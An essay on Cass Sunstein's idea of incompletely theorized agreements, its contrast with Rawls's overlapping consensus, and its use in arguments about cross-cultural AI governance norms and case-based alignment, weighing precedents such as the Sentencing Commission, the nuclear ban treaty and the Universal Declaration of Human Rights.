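# Incompletely Theorized Agreements and Cross-Cultural Norms for AI

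## Sunstein's idea and his reasons for it

An incompletely theorized agreement is one whose parties accept a particular result but do not share, or do not state, a full account of how it follows from their basic values. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species without agreeing on why. Some believe that people have obligations to nature, or to species as such. Others care about the stability of ecosystems, and others hope that some obscure species will one day supply a medicine. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in the mid-1990s to explain how judges with very different convictions can decide cases together. Writers on AI governance have since borrowed it to argue that countries and cultures can share AI norms, meaning standards for building, using or governing artificial intelligence, without first agreeing on ethics.

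The species example comes from *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a pair of Harvard lectures in which Sunstein (1994) asked how law is possible among people who sharply disagree about basic values. A court with several members has to decide many cases quickly, while its members disagree about what liberty or equality requires and sometimes about whether abstract theories are useful at all. Sunstein's answer is that judges agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it. He developed this answer in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* (Sunstein, 1995). The judges' reasoning is no more abstract than the case requires, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular.

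### Three kinds of agreement

For Sunstein, a person has completely theorized a subject if they accept a general theory and every step that connects it to a concrete conclusion. Hardly anyone does this, so most agreements are incompletely theorized, and Sunstein sorts them by which part is missing.

In an agreement on an abstraction, people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong can disagree about abortion, and people who favor racial equality can disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein also calls such an agreement incompletely specified, and he notes that people who took no part in it often end up specifying it. American legislators have created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should leave "a margin of safety", leaving officials to decide what those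 words meant. The drafters of Eastern Europe's new constitutions in the 1990s likewise adopted many abstract provisions and left disputes over their content for later.

In a second kind of agreement, people accept a mid-level principle without agreeing on a theory that justifies it or on what follows from it. For example, they may accept the rule that government may not discriminate by race without having any large theory of equality. They may also disagree about whether the rule forbids affirmative action, or whether it lets a prison separate inmates by race when tensions are severe.

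Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on particulars, where people accept an outcome and a low-level principle that explains it. A low-level principle is a reason close to the case at hand that fits with several grand theories and is not presented as the product of any of them. Drivers can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to the defendant Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. His more contentious example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion in the United States and that the Supreme Court declined to overrule in 1992. Judges could support keeping *Roe* without agreeing on why. They might respect precedent, think the decision protected women's equality or privacy, or think that abortion bans do little to protect fetuses in practice.

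"High" and "low" are comparative words here, like "big" or "old", and Sunstein offers no formula for telling a high-level theory from an intermediate one. In his examples from free speech law, personal autonomy is near the top, as one of the values people cite to justify protecting speech at all. Freedom of speech is lower, followed by the "clear and present danger" test, which lets government restrict speech only if it can show such a danger. The lowest is the verdict that members of the American Nazi Party may march in Skokie, Illinois. The danger test is abstract compared with the Skokie verdict but quite specific compared with autonomy. Anyone who reports an agreement "on particulars" therefore has to say what those particulars are more specific than.

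### The Sentencing Commission

Sunstein's fullest example is the United States Sentencing Commission, a seven-member body that Congress created in the 1980s to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Congress acted because sentences seemed to depend heavily on which judge imposed them. Stephen Breyer, an original member of the Commission who later joined the Supreme Court, described the evidence in a speech, *Federal Sentencing Guidelines Revisited* (Breyer, 1998). In a 1974 experiment, fifty judges sentenced the same twenty offenders from the same reports, and one judge chose three years in prison for an offender to whom another gave twenty.

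Before the Commission began work, almost everyone in the field liked the idea of guidelines. Breyer (1988) writes in *The Federal Sentencing Guidelines and the Key Compromises Upon Which They Rest* that serious political differences appeared once the members started to turn the idea into detailed rules. People had agreed on an abstraction, and their agreement broke down over the specifics, as such agreements ordinarily do.

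The Commission had two philosophies of punishment to consider. Advocates of "just deserts" wanted it to rank crimes by severity and match punishments to the ranking. But the commissioners ranked crimes differently, and Breyer saw that ranking by committee raises punishments across the board without anyone intending it. One member who feels strongly about pollution secures a severe sentence for it, then a second and a third do the same for other crimes. Advocates of deterrence wanted sentences that prevented enough crime to justify their costs. But they had no data that could connect small differences in punishment to differences in crime, and Sunstein doubts that all seven members would have accepted deterrence as the whole purpose of sentencing.

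So the Commission adopted neither theory. It analyzed about 10,000 actual cases and mostly started from the typical past sentence. Where it departed from past practice, it gave reasons specific to the type of case. For example, judges had often put white-collar offenders on probation, but the guidelines generally prescribed a short term of confinement. One argument for the change was that even a brief stay in prison might deter such people well. The commissioners could accept this argument for white-collar crime without accepting deterrence as a general theory of punishment. A decade later, Breyer was still defending the crudeness of the method, and compared fine-grained rankings of offenders to scoring cities for "liveableness" to ten decimal places.

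Sunstein admires the compromise but also warns about it. People can agree on a bad rule. Everyone would understand a law that barred anyone under twenty from working, but the law would be neither just nor efficient. In the same way, the Commission may have built into its guidelines past judgments that reflected "ignorance, confusion, or prejudice". The worry had some basis, since Breyer reported, among other disparities, that black defendants convicted of bank robbery in the South were likely to spend about thirteen months longer in prison than comparable offenders. Averaging past sentences into a single range for everyone narrows the gaps between judges and between regions, but it cannot correct a mistake that most judges shared. For white-collar crimes, for example, the commissioners thought typical practice was wrong, and they needed a reason from outside the record of past practice to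 change it.

### Why stop short of theory?

Sunstein thinks two devices let people settle disputes without first principles. One is a rule, such as the Commission's. The other is analogy, in which a judge starts from a case where the answer seems firm and asks whether the new case is relevantly similar. Sunstein gives seven reasons for settling disputes this way, at least in court.

Sunstein's simplest reason is that these agreements let people who must reach a decision reach one. Judges cannot wait for philosophers to settle what equality means, and a society that reopened its deepest disagreements in every lawsuit would not be stable. This reason is nearly true by definition, since an agreement on particulars is one between people who lack a deeper agreement. His other reasons have to show that such agreements have merits of their own.

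One of these merits is mutual respect. People who disagree about pornography or the Middle East sometimes agree not to discuss it much, out of consideration for each other's convictions. Sunstein thinks judges should extend the same courtesy where they can. For example, those who want to uphold *Roe* would do better not to deny that a fetus is a human being, if their ruling doesn't depend on it. He grants that open disagreement can also express respect, so the argument supports restraint only where judges can decide the case without settling the deeper question.

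A related reason is that when a court decides narrowly, Sunstein writes, losers "lose a decision, but not the world." The judges have not declared the losers' whole outlook inadmissible, and it may prevail in another case. This is one of his better arguments, though its strength depends on there being another case. Courts hear disputes year after year, so losers there can usually expect one.

Sunstein also holds that broad theories of an area of law tend to be too crude for it. A theory on which free speech is all about democracy, or all about autonomy, will conflict with firm judgments about actual disputes, because human goods differ in kind and are not easily measured on one scale. This reason is less neutral than his others because it rests on a view about value that a committed utilitarian would reject. That makes it awkward to offer people as grounds for leaving their theories aside.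 If a rival builds many values into a general theory, Sunstein replies that the theory would still depend on the particular cases for its support.

Sunstein also argues that incompletely theorized agreements leave room for moral change. A legal system with a complete theory of equality would have an answer to everything and no easy way to revise it. American courts instead asked, over decades, whether sex, disability, age or sexual orientation was enough like race to call for similar protection, and their answers changed as people learned more. Sunstein observes that people might liken homosexual relations to incest at one time and later find the comparison bizarre. He has improvement in mind, but openness to revision can lead in any direction. The 1992 convergence on keeping *Roe* lasted until 2022, when a differently composed Supreme Court overruled the decision.

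The last two reasons concern judges' working conditions. The first is that judges have limited time and abilities, so the search for a full theory may be too hard for them, while precedent frees them from thinking every question through again. The second is that low-level reasoning suits a system that has to treat past decisions as fixed, whereas an ambitious theorist in search of coherence would probably have to throw many of them out. The practice can be both loyal to precedent and open to change as long as the precedents are narrow, because a narrow decision fixes little beyond its own result and leaves later judges room to reconsider the reasons.

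### Where high theory belongs

Sunstein defends a presumption against theory rather than a ban, and judges may set it aside for good reason. They may need a more ambitious argument to resolve a real problem, or to confront a commitment that rests on a plain error of fact or logic or that denies the basic dignity of some human beings. Analogies can also push judges toward theory. Officials might agree, for example, that a ban on same-sex marriage resembles a ban on marriage between uncles and nieces. A critic who wants to show that the comparison fails then has to explain which differences matter and why.

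Sunstein's presumption is also meant specifically for judges. Courts lack the tools to carry out large social reforms, they often cannot see the wider effects of changing a single rule, and they have no democratic mandate to impose a philosophy on everyone else. He connects this with the rule of law, which exists partly to stop officials from deciding cases by their own deepest beliefs. In democratic arenas, by contrast, he says there is "no taboo, presumptive or otherwise" on appeals to high-level theories of the right or the good, and that such theories played a part in the Civil War, the New Deal, and the women's and environmental movements. He thinks incompletely theorized agreements are also useful in workplaces, families and legislatures; a legislature wrote the law on endangered species, for example. But his detailed argument concerns judges, so whether it also applies to states has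 to be considered separately.

### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Sunstein's idea resembles what John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, called an "overlapping consensus", in which people agree on political principles but each support them from their own moral or religious outlook. Rawls (1987) argued in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that a settlement based only on the interests of individuals or groups cannot be stable, because it lasts only while circumstances happen to favor it. He wanted a conception of justice that people with opposing doctrines could each affirm, and keep affirming over generations.

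The supporters of endangered species protection look like a small overlapping consensus, since each group reaches the same law from its own starting point. In a footnote to the lectures, Sunstein accepts that his idea and Rawls's overlapping consensus are related, and that both aim at stability among people with different views of life, but he calls them "far from the same". Sunstein's idea is that people who disagree on general principles can often agree on individual cases. He says Rawls is more interested in "the opposite possibility", that people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions and then put that agreement to political use. Sunstein accepts that this happens too, but doubts how far it extends, because citizens of actual democracies disagree about what is right as well as what is good, and a fair number of them distrust abstractions altogether.

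Another difference, which the footnote doesn't mention, is that Rawls's citizens have moral or religious outlooks and find support for the shared principles within them, while the participants in Sunstein's agreements may have no high-level theory, or may find theoretical disputes "irrelevant, confusing, or annoying". People therefore need less in common to agree on particulars than to reach an overlapping consensus, but their agreement also gives them less guidance in later disputes. Shared principles of justice can guide a society through disputes that nobody foresaw, while two judges who agree about one case may have to start again with the next.

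### From the courtroom to the constitution

Sunstein expanded the lectures into a book, *Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (1996), where he argues more broadly that incompletely theorized agreements are the core of legal reasoning. On this view, the famous cases in which a high court announces a grand principle of liberty or equality are exceptions, and perhaps should be. Separate chapters cover analogy, the rule of law and casuistry, the practice of reasoning from case to case. The book is also a polemic against those who want law to follow a comprehensive theory, among them the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who became one of the idea's main critics. Sunstein thinks fundamental disputes about values belong chiefly with elected legislatures.

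The second edition (2018) updates the examples and adds a chapter on "trimming", or trying to steer between opposing positions. Sunstein's earlier article *Trimming* (2009) distinguishes trimmers who simply take the middle course from those who try to preserve what is deepest in each position. The second sort has to examine the positions closely, whereas the parties to an agreement on particulars can leave each other's deepest commitments alone.

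A later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007), bears more directly on agreements between large and divided groups. It drops the middle category and keeps two kinds of agreement. Agreements on abstractions such as freedom of speech or equality under the law make it possible to write a constitution, because people who could never settle what the words require can still adopt them. Agreements on particular doctrines and practices then make it possible to live under that constitution. Agreeing on abstractions is easier when someone else can settle the particulars later, and framers who leave "equality" undefined can usually count on courts to decide with authority, case by case, what it means.

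## The case for AI norms without shared foundations

Countries that adopt broad principles for AI have no common court to decide what those principles require, so agreement on particulars would be useful, if countries with different moral traditions can reach it. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), a group of researchers working in Britain and China, think they often can. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* argues that cooperation on AI norms doesn't have to wait for a consensus on ethics. It focuses mainly on cooperation between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other, because these regions have an outsized influence on how AI develops.

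### Misunderstanding and mistrust

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that values differ between East Asia and the West, but they think misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust over AI between the two regions than people often suppose.

One of their examples is privacy. China's Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019, and that November it banned 100 of them for failing to meet privacy standards, yet Western commentators tend to describe China as lax about personal data. Chinese observers, in turn, often take the United States to represent the whole West, and so miss how much American and European privacy rules differ.

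Their other main example is China's social credit system. The scholars they cite describe a web of separate platforms, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores, whereas many people in the West imagine a single score by which the government rates 1.4 billion citizens. Many of the measures target problems such as fraud and corruption in local government, and some components, including blacklists, also exist in democracies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues still expect parts of the system to deserve concern.

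Language makes such errors harder to correct. Chinese AI researchers usually know English, while few of their English-speaking colleagues can read Chinese. A 2017 book on AI strategy by the Chinese technology company Tencent, which included a long analysis of ethics and governance, received little coverage in English. Even the figures Americans commonly quote for China's public spending on AI research may be wrong by a factor of ten.

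These corrections are useful, but they don't show how much of the mistrust is mistaken. The app bans restrain companies, for example, while much of the Western worry about privacy in China concerns the state. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues mention the use of AI to track China's Uighur minority as a possible source of mistrust, and better information wouldn't necessarily reassure anyone about that. They also expect deep disagreements to remain about how the individual, society and the state should relate to each other. Their examples support the more modest conclusion that people should find out what another country's policy is before they attribute it to different values.

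### Which issues need a common norm?

Even where countries disagree, they may not need a common norm. Cultures may weigh the trade-offs in health care differently, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think regional standards for medical AI may be both possible and necessary. Countries do need a common norm for military AI, because automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than people can exercise judgment. Each country might gain an advantage by building these systems, but the overall effect could be destabilizing. Countries also need some agreement when a company develops a system in one region and people use it in another.

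Several cultures should take part in deciding which issues belong in which group, since otherwise one or two powerful countries could impose their answer. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggest that it might be easier to start with agreements to avoid particular bad outcomes, because people everywhere care about safety and security.

This step shortens the list of issues on which countries have to agree, but the ones that remain aren't necessarily easy. Military AI is near the top of the list because each country has a reason to avoid limits on what it can do.

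### From Sunstein to overlapping consensus

For the issues that remain, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that countries can agree on concrete norms while disagreeing about abstract values. In a single sentence, they cite Sunstein's observation that people who disagree on fundamental matters can often agree on specific cases, and that law and pluralistic societies depend on this. They don't discuss his low-level principles, his account of analogy or his reasons for thinking that judges in particular should avoid theory.

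They then turn to overlapping consensus, which they call a "related idea", and most of what follows depends on it. They think different cultures may support the same norms and practical guidelines for different reasons, and that a norm will be more robust if several philosophies support it. Finding such norms, they think, may do much more to secure the benefits of AI than searching for shared fundamental values.

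Sunstein distinguished incompletely theorized agreements from overlapping consensus. Incompletely theorized agreements are easier to reach, while an overlapping consensus is supposed to last because each party supports it from its own outlook. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues want norms with both advantages. Such norms may exist, but a government's acceptance of a rule is not evidence that anyone has grounded the rule in that country's traditions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also say they would be concerned if cultures agreed for reasons with little normative content, so many ordinary diplomatic bargains would fall short of their standard.

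The level of agreement also differs. Sunstein's judges agree about the case in front of them, whereas a norm or guideline for AI has to cover many cases nobody has seen yet.

### The nuclear weapons ban

One precedent they cite is the nuclear weapons ban treaty, which they say would have been impossible if practical agreement required consensus on fundamental ethical questions. In 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the treaty, which forbids its members to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. Its members include Austria, Bangladesh, the Holy See, South Africa and Thailand, so states with very different religious and political traditions have accepted the same specific prohibition.

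However, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any member of NATO. The United States, Canada, China, Japan and South Korea, which are among the countries whose cooperation on AI most concerns ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, are all outside the treaty. These countries have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally that has them, and differences in moral philosophy do little to explain why they stayed out. The treaty is therefore good evidence that countries can agree on a practical rule despite ethical disagreement, but poor evidence that the countries a rule would constrain most will accept it. A comparable AI treaty might be one on autonomous weapons joined only by countries without them.

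Cold War arms control is a better precedent in this respect, because the rivals themselves took part. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who mention it later for another purpose, credit a community of experts with giving both sides a shared understanding of the problem. The Americans and the Soviets did not share a political philosophy, but they came to agree on some of the reasoning behind their agreements as well as on the result.

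### The human rights precedent

The other precedent is human rights, and here ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues rely on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, asked what a genuine international consensus on human rights would be like, and suggested an overlapping consensus like Rawls's, but among countries, religious communities and civilizations. They would be "content to live in this consensus", as he puts it in the version that appeared as Dissent's *A World Consensus on Human Rights?*

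ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think a well-grounded consensus on AI norms is plausible, citing Taylor's example of Buddhism. Buddhism and Western philosophies differ over the importance of the human agent and its place in the cosmos, yet both seem to support the same human rights. However, a tradition can contain ideas that support a norm even if most of its followers, or their governments, don't accept it. Taylor's opening definition describes what an unforced consensus would be but doesn't show that the world has one.

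The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, is the obvious example of agreement on norms without shared foundations. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in some of the deliberations behind it, liked to say that people with opposed views agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". Sunstein repeats the remark in *Rights of Passage*, his New Republic review of legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon's history of the Declaration.

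The drafting history supports Maritain's view. Early meetings went badly when delegates tried to settle what a human being is. Lebanon's Charles Malik wanted to put the individual above any national or cultural group, while the Yugoslav delegate insisted that "the social principle comes first". Malik later proposed the phrase "endowed by their Creator", Brazil wanted a reference to the image of God, and others wanted to say that people have rights "by nature". P.C. Chang of China persuaded the delegates to mention neither God nor nature.

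Meanwhile UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, sent a questionnaire about human rights to thinkers from many traditions. Some non-Western respondents said that their traditions lacked the term "rights" but had a similar idea. Others put duties first, including Gandhi, who wrote that all rights come "from duty well done". UNESCO's committee of philosophers concluded that different philosophies supported a set of common convictions. Glendon cites this as evidence that people exaggerate cultural differences over basic values.

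Drawing on archival research, the anthropologist Mark Goodale disputes this account. In *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), his edited history of the survey, he argues that the respondents were mostly Western and that their answers were too varied to show a universal consensus. If he is right, we can't use the survey to determine whether the world's traditions support the same rights.

Sunstein raises a different doubt, asking whether Christianity, Judaism and Islam clearly support equal rights in marriage or the freedom to leave one's religion. His answer is "not no, but it is not exactly yes". The people who accepted the Declaration were choosing which parts of their traditions to draw on, and also bargaining. He thinks the final text was probably nobody's first choice, but enough countries found it good enough. This is quite different from Taylor's picture, in which each party finds the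 norms right by its own standards.

### What kind of agreement is the Declaration?

Sunstein takes Glendon's history to show that people can agree on particular practices while disagreeing on more general questions. On that reading, the Declaration is an agreement on particulars, but much of its text looks more general. Many articles name a general right, such as the right to work or to freedom of expression, and leave open why people have it and what it requires. The delegates largely settled their dispute over social and economic rights by adding that each state would implement them according to its own "organization and resources".

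The Declaration is therefore closest to Sunstein's category of agreement on a mid-level principle. Article 2 contains his example, a rule against racial discrimination.

Several of the Declaration's more specific provisions drew objections. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion and to equal rights for husbands and wives, and South Africa to the ban on racial distinctions. Both abstained, as did most of the Soviet bloc, and the Declaration passed with 48 votes in favor, none against and eight abstentions. The judges Sunstein describes can often get past a dispute by turning to more specific questions, but these delegates sometimes disagreed over the specifics.

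They also disagreed about enforcement. France, Lebanon and Cuba were among the countries that wanted an international court or monitoring agency, but the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to block any such commitment. Two covenants that turned the rights into binding law took effect only in 1976, and the United States did not ratify the one on civil and political rights until 1992. In The New Republic, Sunstein observes that states find it fairly easy to accept principles in the abstract, and that many states that accepted the Declaration violate it every day.

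Still, more than ninety constitutions draw on the Declaration, and dissidents and human rights monitors have cited it against their governments. For AI, it is a good precedent for adopting principles without agreeing on their foundations, but weaker evidence that countries will also agree on what to do.

### Agreement among AI researchers

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to disagreements among people who work on AI policy. Some concentrate on present harms, such as algorithmic bias, and others on the long-term risks of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas propose that the two groups work together on selected policies without settling their differences, but only when the theoretical disagreement looks intractable and they urgently need to address a shared practical problem. A disagreement can be intractable because nobody is likely to resolve it soon,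 or because people lack the time and capacity to work through it.

One proposal is to regulate AI tools that allow authorities to shape what people see and believe, either by restricting the tools or by making the people behind them accountable. Researchers with near-term concerns might support this because they worry about surveillance and manipulation today. Those with long-term concerns might fear that one generation could use such tools to fix its values in place indefinitely. The two groups would support the same policy for different reasons, as supporters of endangered species protection do.

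The two groups should find it easier to agree than rival states would, because both already want responsible AI policy and disagree largely about evidence and about what anyone can usefully do now. But the two conditions could also help governments decide when to stop looking for deeper agreement. Military systems that might escalate a conflict plausibly meet both conditions. Differences over medical AI often won't meet the second, since countries can keep their own standards. Stix and Maas regard even a justified agreement of this kind as a stopgap, and the next section covers the limits they acknowledge.

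### Agreement on cases in AI training

Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration when it wrote an early set of principles for training its Claude models, using a method it calls Constitutional AI. Like the articles of the Declaration, such principles leave a lot open. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that a model told only to be "fair" will apply whatever sense of the word it acquired from its training data, and its developers can't easily predict the result. Case-based alignment is meant to reduce this problem by supplementing or replacing principles with judgments about example cases.

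Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a four-step process for collecting these judgments, and illustrate it with requests for legal advice:

1. Researchers gather "seed" cases, which are questions to an AI system where people's values may conflict over the right response. Feng and colleagues collected 33, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy.
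2. Experts identify the features of each case that affect which response is appropriate. Feng and colleagues held six workshops with 20 legal experts from the United States and Britain, who considered responses ranging from a refusal to specific advice. For the game company, one relevant feature was whether any of the users were children.
3. A language model generates new cases by varying those features. For example, the game company's advertisers collect data in one version and not in another.
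4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and they correct cases that are unclear or make no sense.

An AI system could then treat the rated cases as precedents when it answers a new question. Feng and colleagues cite Sunstein's work on legal reasoning, and their method resembles it in that people can rate a response without agreeing on a moral theory. But Sunstein's judges agree on at least a modest reason for their result, while a rating from one to five includes no reason. Without a reason, it is harder to tell which features of a case should matter in the next one.

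Caputo objects that experts narrow the range of views when they choose which features matter. He would start with principles that members of the public choose for themselves. Anthropic has tried something similar with about a thousand people, but the principles most of them favored applied to everyone. Under Caputo's proposal, a language model would generate cases that involve several principles and present them to people who had chosen different principles. If many of them chose the same answer, the case would count as an incompletely theorized agreement, and a model could use it as a fixed point for later cases.

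This gives researchers something to count, which few other uses of Sunstein's term do, but the measure is rough. Someone who chooses "fairness" from a list and someone who chooses "honesty" may have the same religion and similar politics, so their agreement on a case would not show that they had agreed despite a deep difference. They may also have reached the same answer by noticing different things about the case, and then they could easily disagree about the next one. Caputo suggests elsewhere in the essay that participants could explain their answers in writing, which would help researchers find out why they agreed.

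Caputo set out a shorter version of the proposal in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), hoping it would help people reason about alignment across cultures, and left empirical testing for later. In the 2026 essay he also calls for experiments, and notes that nobody had used the case-based approach to train a language model when he wrote the original text in 2024. Neither Caputo nor Feng and colleagues report a test across cultures. A convincing test would have people in several countries judge the same cases, and would separately establish that their moral or religious outlooks differed.

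## The case for requiring shared reasons

People use the reasons behind a norm to criticize those who break it and to decide cases that nobody foresaw. Both tasks may become harder if the parties to an AI norm accept it for different reasons. Some philosophers therefore think that people need to share reasons as well as rules.

### Thin norms

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, raised this concern about information technology in *What Should We Share?* (2009), a decade before the same question came up for AI. He holds that a shared norm has to let its parties legitimately condemn anyone who fails to follow it. He thinks norms that cultures share without sharing values tend to fail this test because they are either "open", meaning each culture can interpret them in its own way, or "thin", meaning they have no substantial moral content.

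Wong's example of openness is the work of Charles Ess, who argued that a term such as "privacy" can have different meanings across cultures, all pointing to one central idea. Wong objects that Ess doesn't explain what counts as pointing to the same idea. Without that explanation, two governments could adopt contradictory policies and both claim to be following the norm.

The other possibility is to give the norm one meaning and let each culture justify it differently, which is much closer to what ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues propose for AI. For example, a Western argument for privacy might appeal to individual autonomy, while a Buddhist one might treat privacy as a defense against greed and the desire for power. Wong objects that every culture contains several moral outlooks. Western utilitarians often justify a norm that defenders of duty-based ethics reject, and Chinese culture includes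 Confucian, Daoist and Zen traditions, with further divisions within Confucianism. A culture may therefore have good arguments both for and against a norm, and no neutral judge to choose between them.

Another philosopher, Johnny Søraker, had suggested relying on pragmatic arguments, which assume as little as possible about morality or politics. For example, someone might try to show the Chinese government that heavy internet surveillance harms its own interests. Wong accepts that such arguments may be the most effective ones available. But if the government ignores them, critics can accuse it only of incompetence. He also suspects that pragmatic arguments assume economic progress is the most basic value, an assumption that isn't neutral between cultures and can disguise an attempt to dominate them. An agreement based on benefits also looks fragile, since a government has less reason to keep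 it once the benefits stop.

Wong's test is easier to pass than he suggests. A government that promises to follow a rule and secretly breaks it has done something wrong, whatever its reason for promising. Critics can also appeal to the government's own reason. If it defended privacy as a protection against greed, they can condemn it for selling its citizens' data. Wong would prefer cultures to share basic values, such as human flourishing, though he doesn't specify which ones. But people within a single culture also disagree about flourishing, so his alternative has the same problem he found with moral justifications.

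The usual reply to the charge of fragility is that a norm is sturdier if several outlooks support it than if it rests on one theory. That depends on how many of its supporters the norm needs. Suppose three groups support a rule for different reasons, and each group independently has a 90% chance of still accepting its reason in ten years. There is about a 97% chance that at least two groups will still support the rule, but only a 73% chance that all three will. A law that needs only a majority is therefore more likely to last than if everyone relied on one shared reason with a 90% chance of surviving. But if a treaty is useless unless every party stays, as a limit on military AI between rivals might be, it would be more likely to last with a single shared reason.

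### Dworkin's case for theory

Ronald Dworkin's objection to Sunstein is about consistency. In a 1997 lecture, *In Praise of Theory*, he argued that judges can't know in advance how much theory a case will need. They normally start with the dispute in front of them, and a modest principle may settle it. But sometimes that principle conflicts with other decisions they accept. They then have to look for a more general principle that explains which decisions were right, a step Dworkin called "justificatory ascent". Sunstein replied the same year in *From Theory to Practice*, and returned to the dispute in a 2006 review of Dworkin's book *Justice in Robes* for The New Republic.

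*Virtues and Verdicts*, a review in The New Republic, explains Dworkin's method using the question of whether dying patients have a constitutional right to a doctor's help in ending their lives. The US Supreme Court had already protected some private choices, such as living with family members. Dworkin argues that judges can't say whether assisted suicide belongs with those choices until they know why the choices deserved protection. To know that, he thinks, they have to find the principle that fits the earlier decisions and shows them in the best moral light.

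He thinks analogy can't replace this step, because "analogies without principles are blind". An abortion resembles infanticide in some ways, an appendectomy in others, and the destruction of a work of art in still others. A judge needs a principle to decide which resemblance matters.

The objection also matters for justice, because if nobody has to state a general principle, a group can be treated worse than others in the same position without anyone having to defend the difference. The Sentencing Commission ran this risk when it started from typical past sentences. An AI norm could have the same fault if governments required a human to review automated decisions about loans but not about asylum claims, simply because the loan rule was easier to negotiate. Anyone who considered why human review matters would struggle to justify the difference.

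Sunstein concedes in The New Republic that analogy needs principles, and that any method of interpreting a constitution needs a moral or political defense. But he replies that "some principles are more controversial than others", and that judges can often choose one that people with different theories accept. People who disagree about what equality means, for example, now agree that the government may not discriminate against women. Sometimes people can agree once they better understand the consequences. If school vouchers clearly improved education without causing religious strife or favoring a creed, people with very different views about religion might all accept them.

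Sunstein's main reply is that judges make moral mistakes. The Supreme Court has struck down minimum-wage laws, limits on working hours and campaign finance reform, and he expects Dworkin would reject most such rulings on moral grounds. Judges who know their moral reasoning is unreliable have a moral reason to rely on it less, especially when they would be overriding an elected legislature. His argument from mutual respect supports the same conclusion.

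This argument is a strong one against ambitious theory in court, but it gives us less reason to trust judgments about particular cases. Those judgments can be wrong too, and comparing them under a general principle is one way to find the errors. Sunstein's worry about overriding legislatures also has little force when governments negotiate with each other, because a government can usually decline a norm it disagrees with.

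### Can the argument move from courts to states?

A judge has to decide even a difficult case. Precedent limits what the judge can say, and the losing party has to obey the ruling. States, by contrast, can postpone a decision, refuse to sign an agreement, or sign it and leave later. If they disagree about what it requires, they may have no court to ask, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Even then, its ruling binds only those states, and only in that case.

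Two of Sunstein's reasons apply to states with little change. The first is mutual respect. A government can sign a rule about AI without declaring another country's religion or constitution mistaken, which may matter more between countries than between colleagues on a court. The second is that broad theories are often too crude for the problems they are supposed to solve. If a single theory can't cover all of free speech law in one country, it is unlikely to do better with AI across fifty countries.

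His point that shallow agreement lets people reach decisions also applies here, but with less force. Governments that fail to agree keep their own policies, which may be harmless for medical AI but dangerous for military systems. His point about limited time and ability is also weaker here, but it still applies. Governments can spend years on a treaty and consult philosophers, but nobody knows how AI will develop, so they may still be unable to work out a full theory in time. They also have no body of precedent to rely on.

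Sunstein's argument that losers may win another case is weaker for norms negotiated between states. A state that dislikes a proposed norm can stay out, so the losers may be people who had no say in the negotiations and have no guarantee of being heard later. His argument about moral change is also weaker, because new lawsuits regularly let courts reconsider, while a treaty usually stays the same until the parties agree to amend it. Both arguments can still hold if states create a procedure for reopening questions.

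The argument from loyalty to precedent is the only one that fails, because states have no general duty to extend one agreement to the next dispute.

The power of the leading AI states and companies widens the difference from courts. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues say it is unclear how far existing alliances can shape the behavior of the United States, China and the multinational companies based there. Even if many groups accepted an ethical framework, it would be hard to enforce against the most powerful developers. But shared reasons wouldn't solve this problem. A government can sincerely accept the argument for a limit on military AI and still break it because it expects to gain an advantage. States mainly lack a way to check compliance and settle disputes, and they could create one for a specific rule without agreeing on a theory.

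### Brittle and vague agreements

Stix and Maas, who propose incompletely theorized agreements for AI researchers, warn that these agreements can be brittle. Because the parties act quickly and don't examine their differences, they may not know the conditions under which they agree. When a new question about AI comes up, they could discover that they had never agreed about it, and cooperation might suddenly break down.

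An early agreement can also end a useful conversation. Two groups might settle on one policy when a longer discussion would have led both to prefer another. For this reason, Stix and Maas think people need deeper inquiry over longer periods. They add that anyone who recommends a stopgap assumes that AI issues are urgent and that the underlying debate won't end soon. Others could dispute either assumption.

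Stix and Maas's most serious warning is about agreements that are supposed to be practical but stop at vague principles. A statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" gives a company or regulator almost nothing to do, unlike a certification scheme that puts AI products through specified safety tests. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because the parties have made it harder to discuss their disagreement about principles openly and haven't gained a policy in return. In Sunstein's terms, the parties have mistaken an agreement on an abstraction for an agreement on particulars. Countries that promise responsible AI may also lack agencies like those that decide what "reasonable" means in American law.

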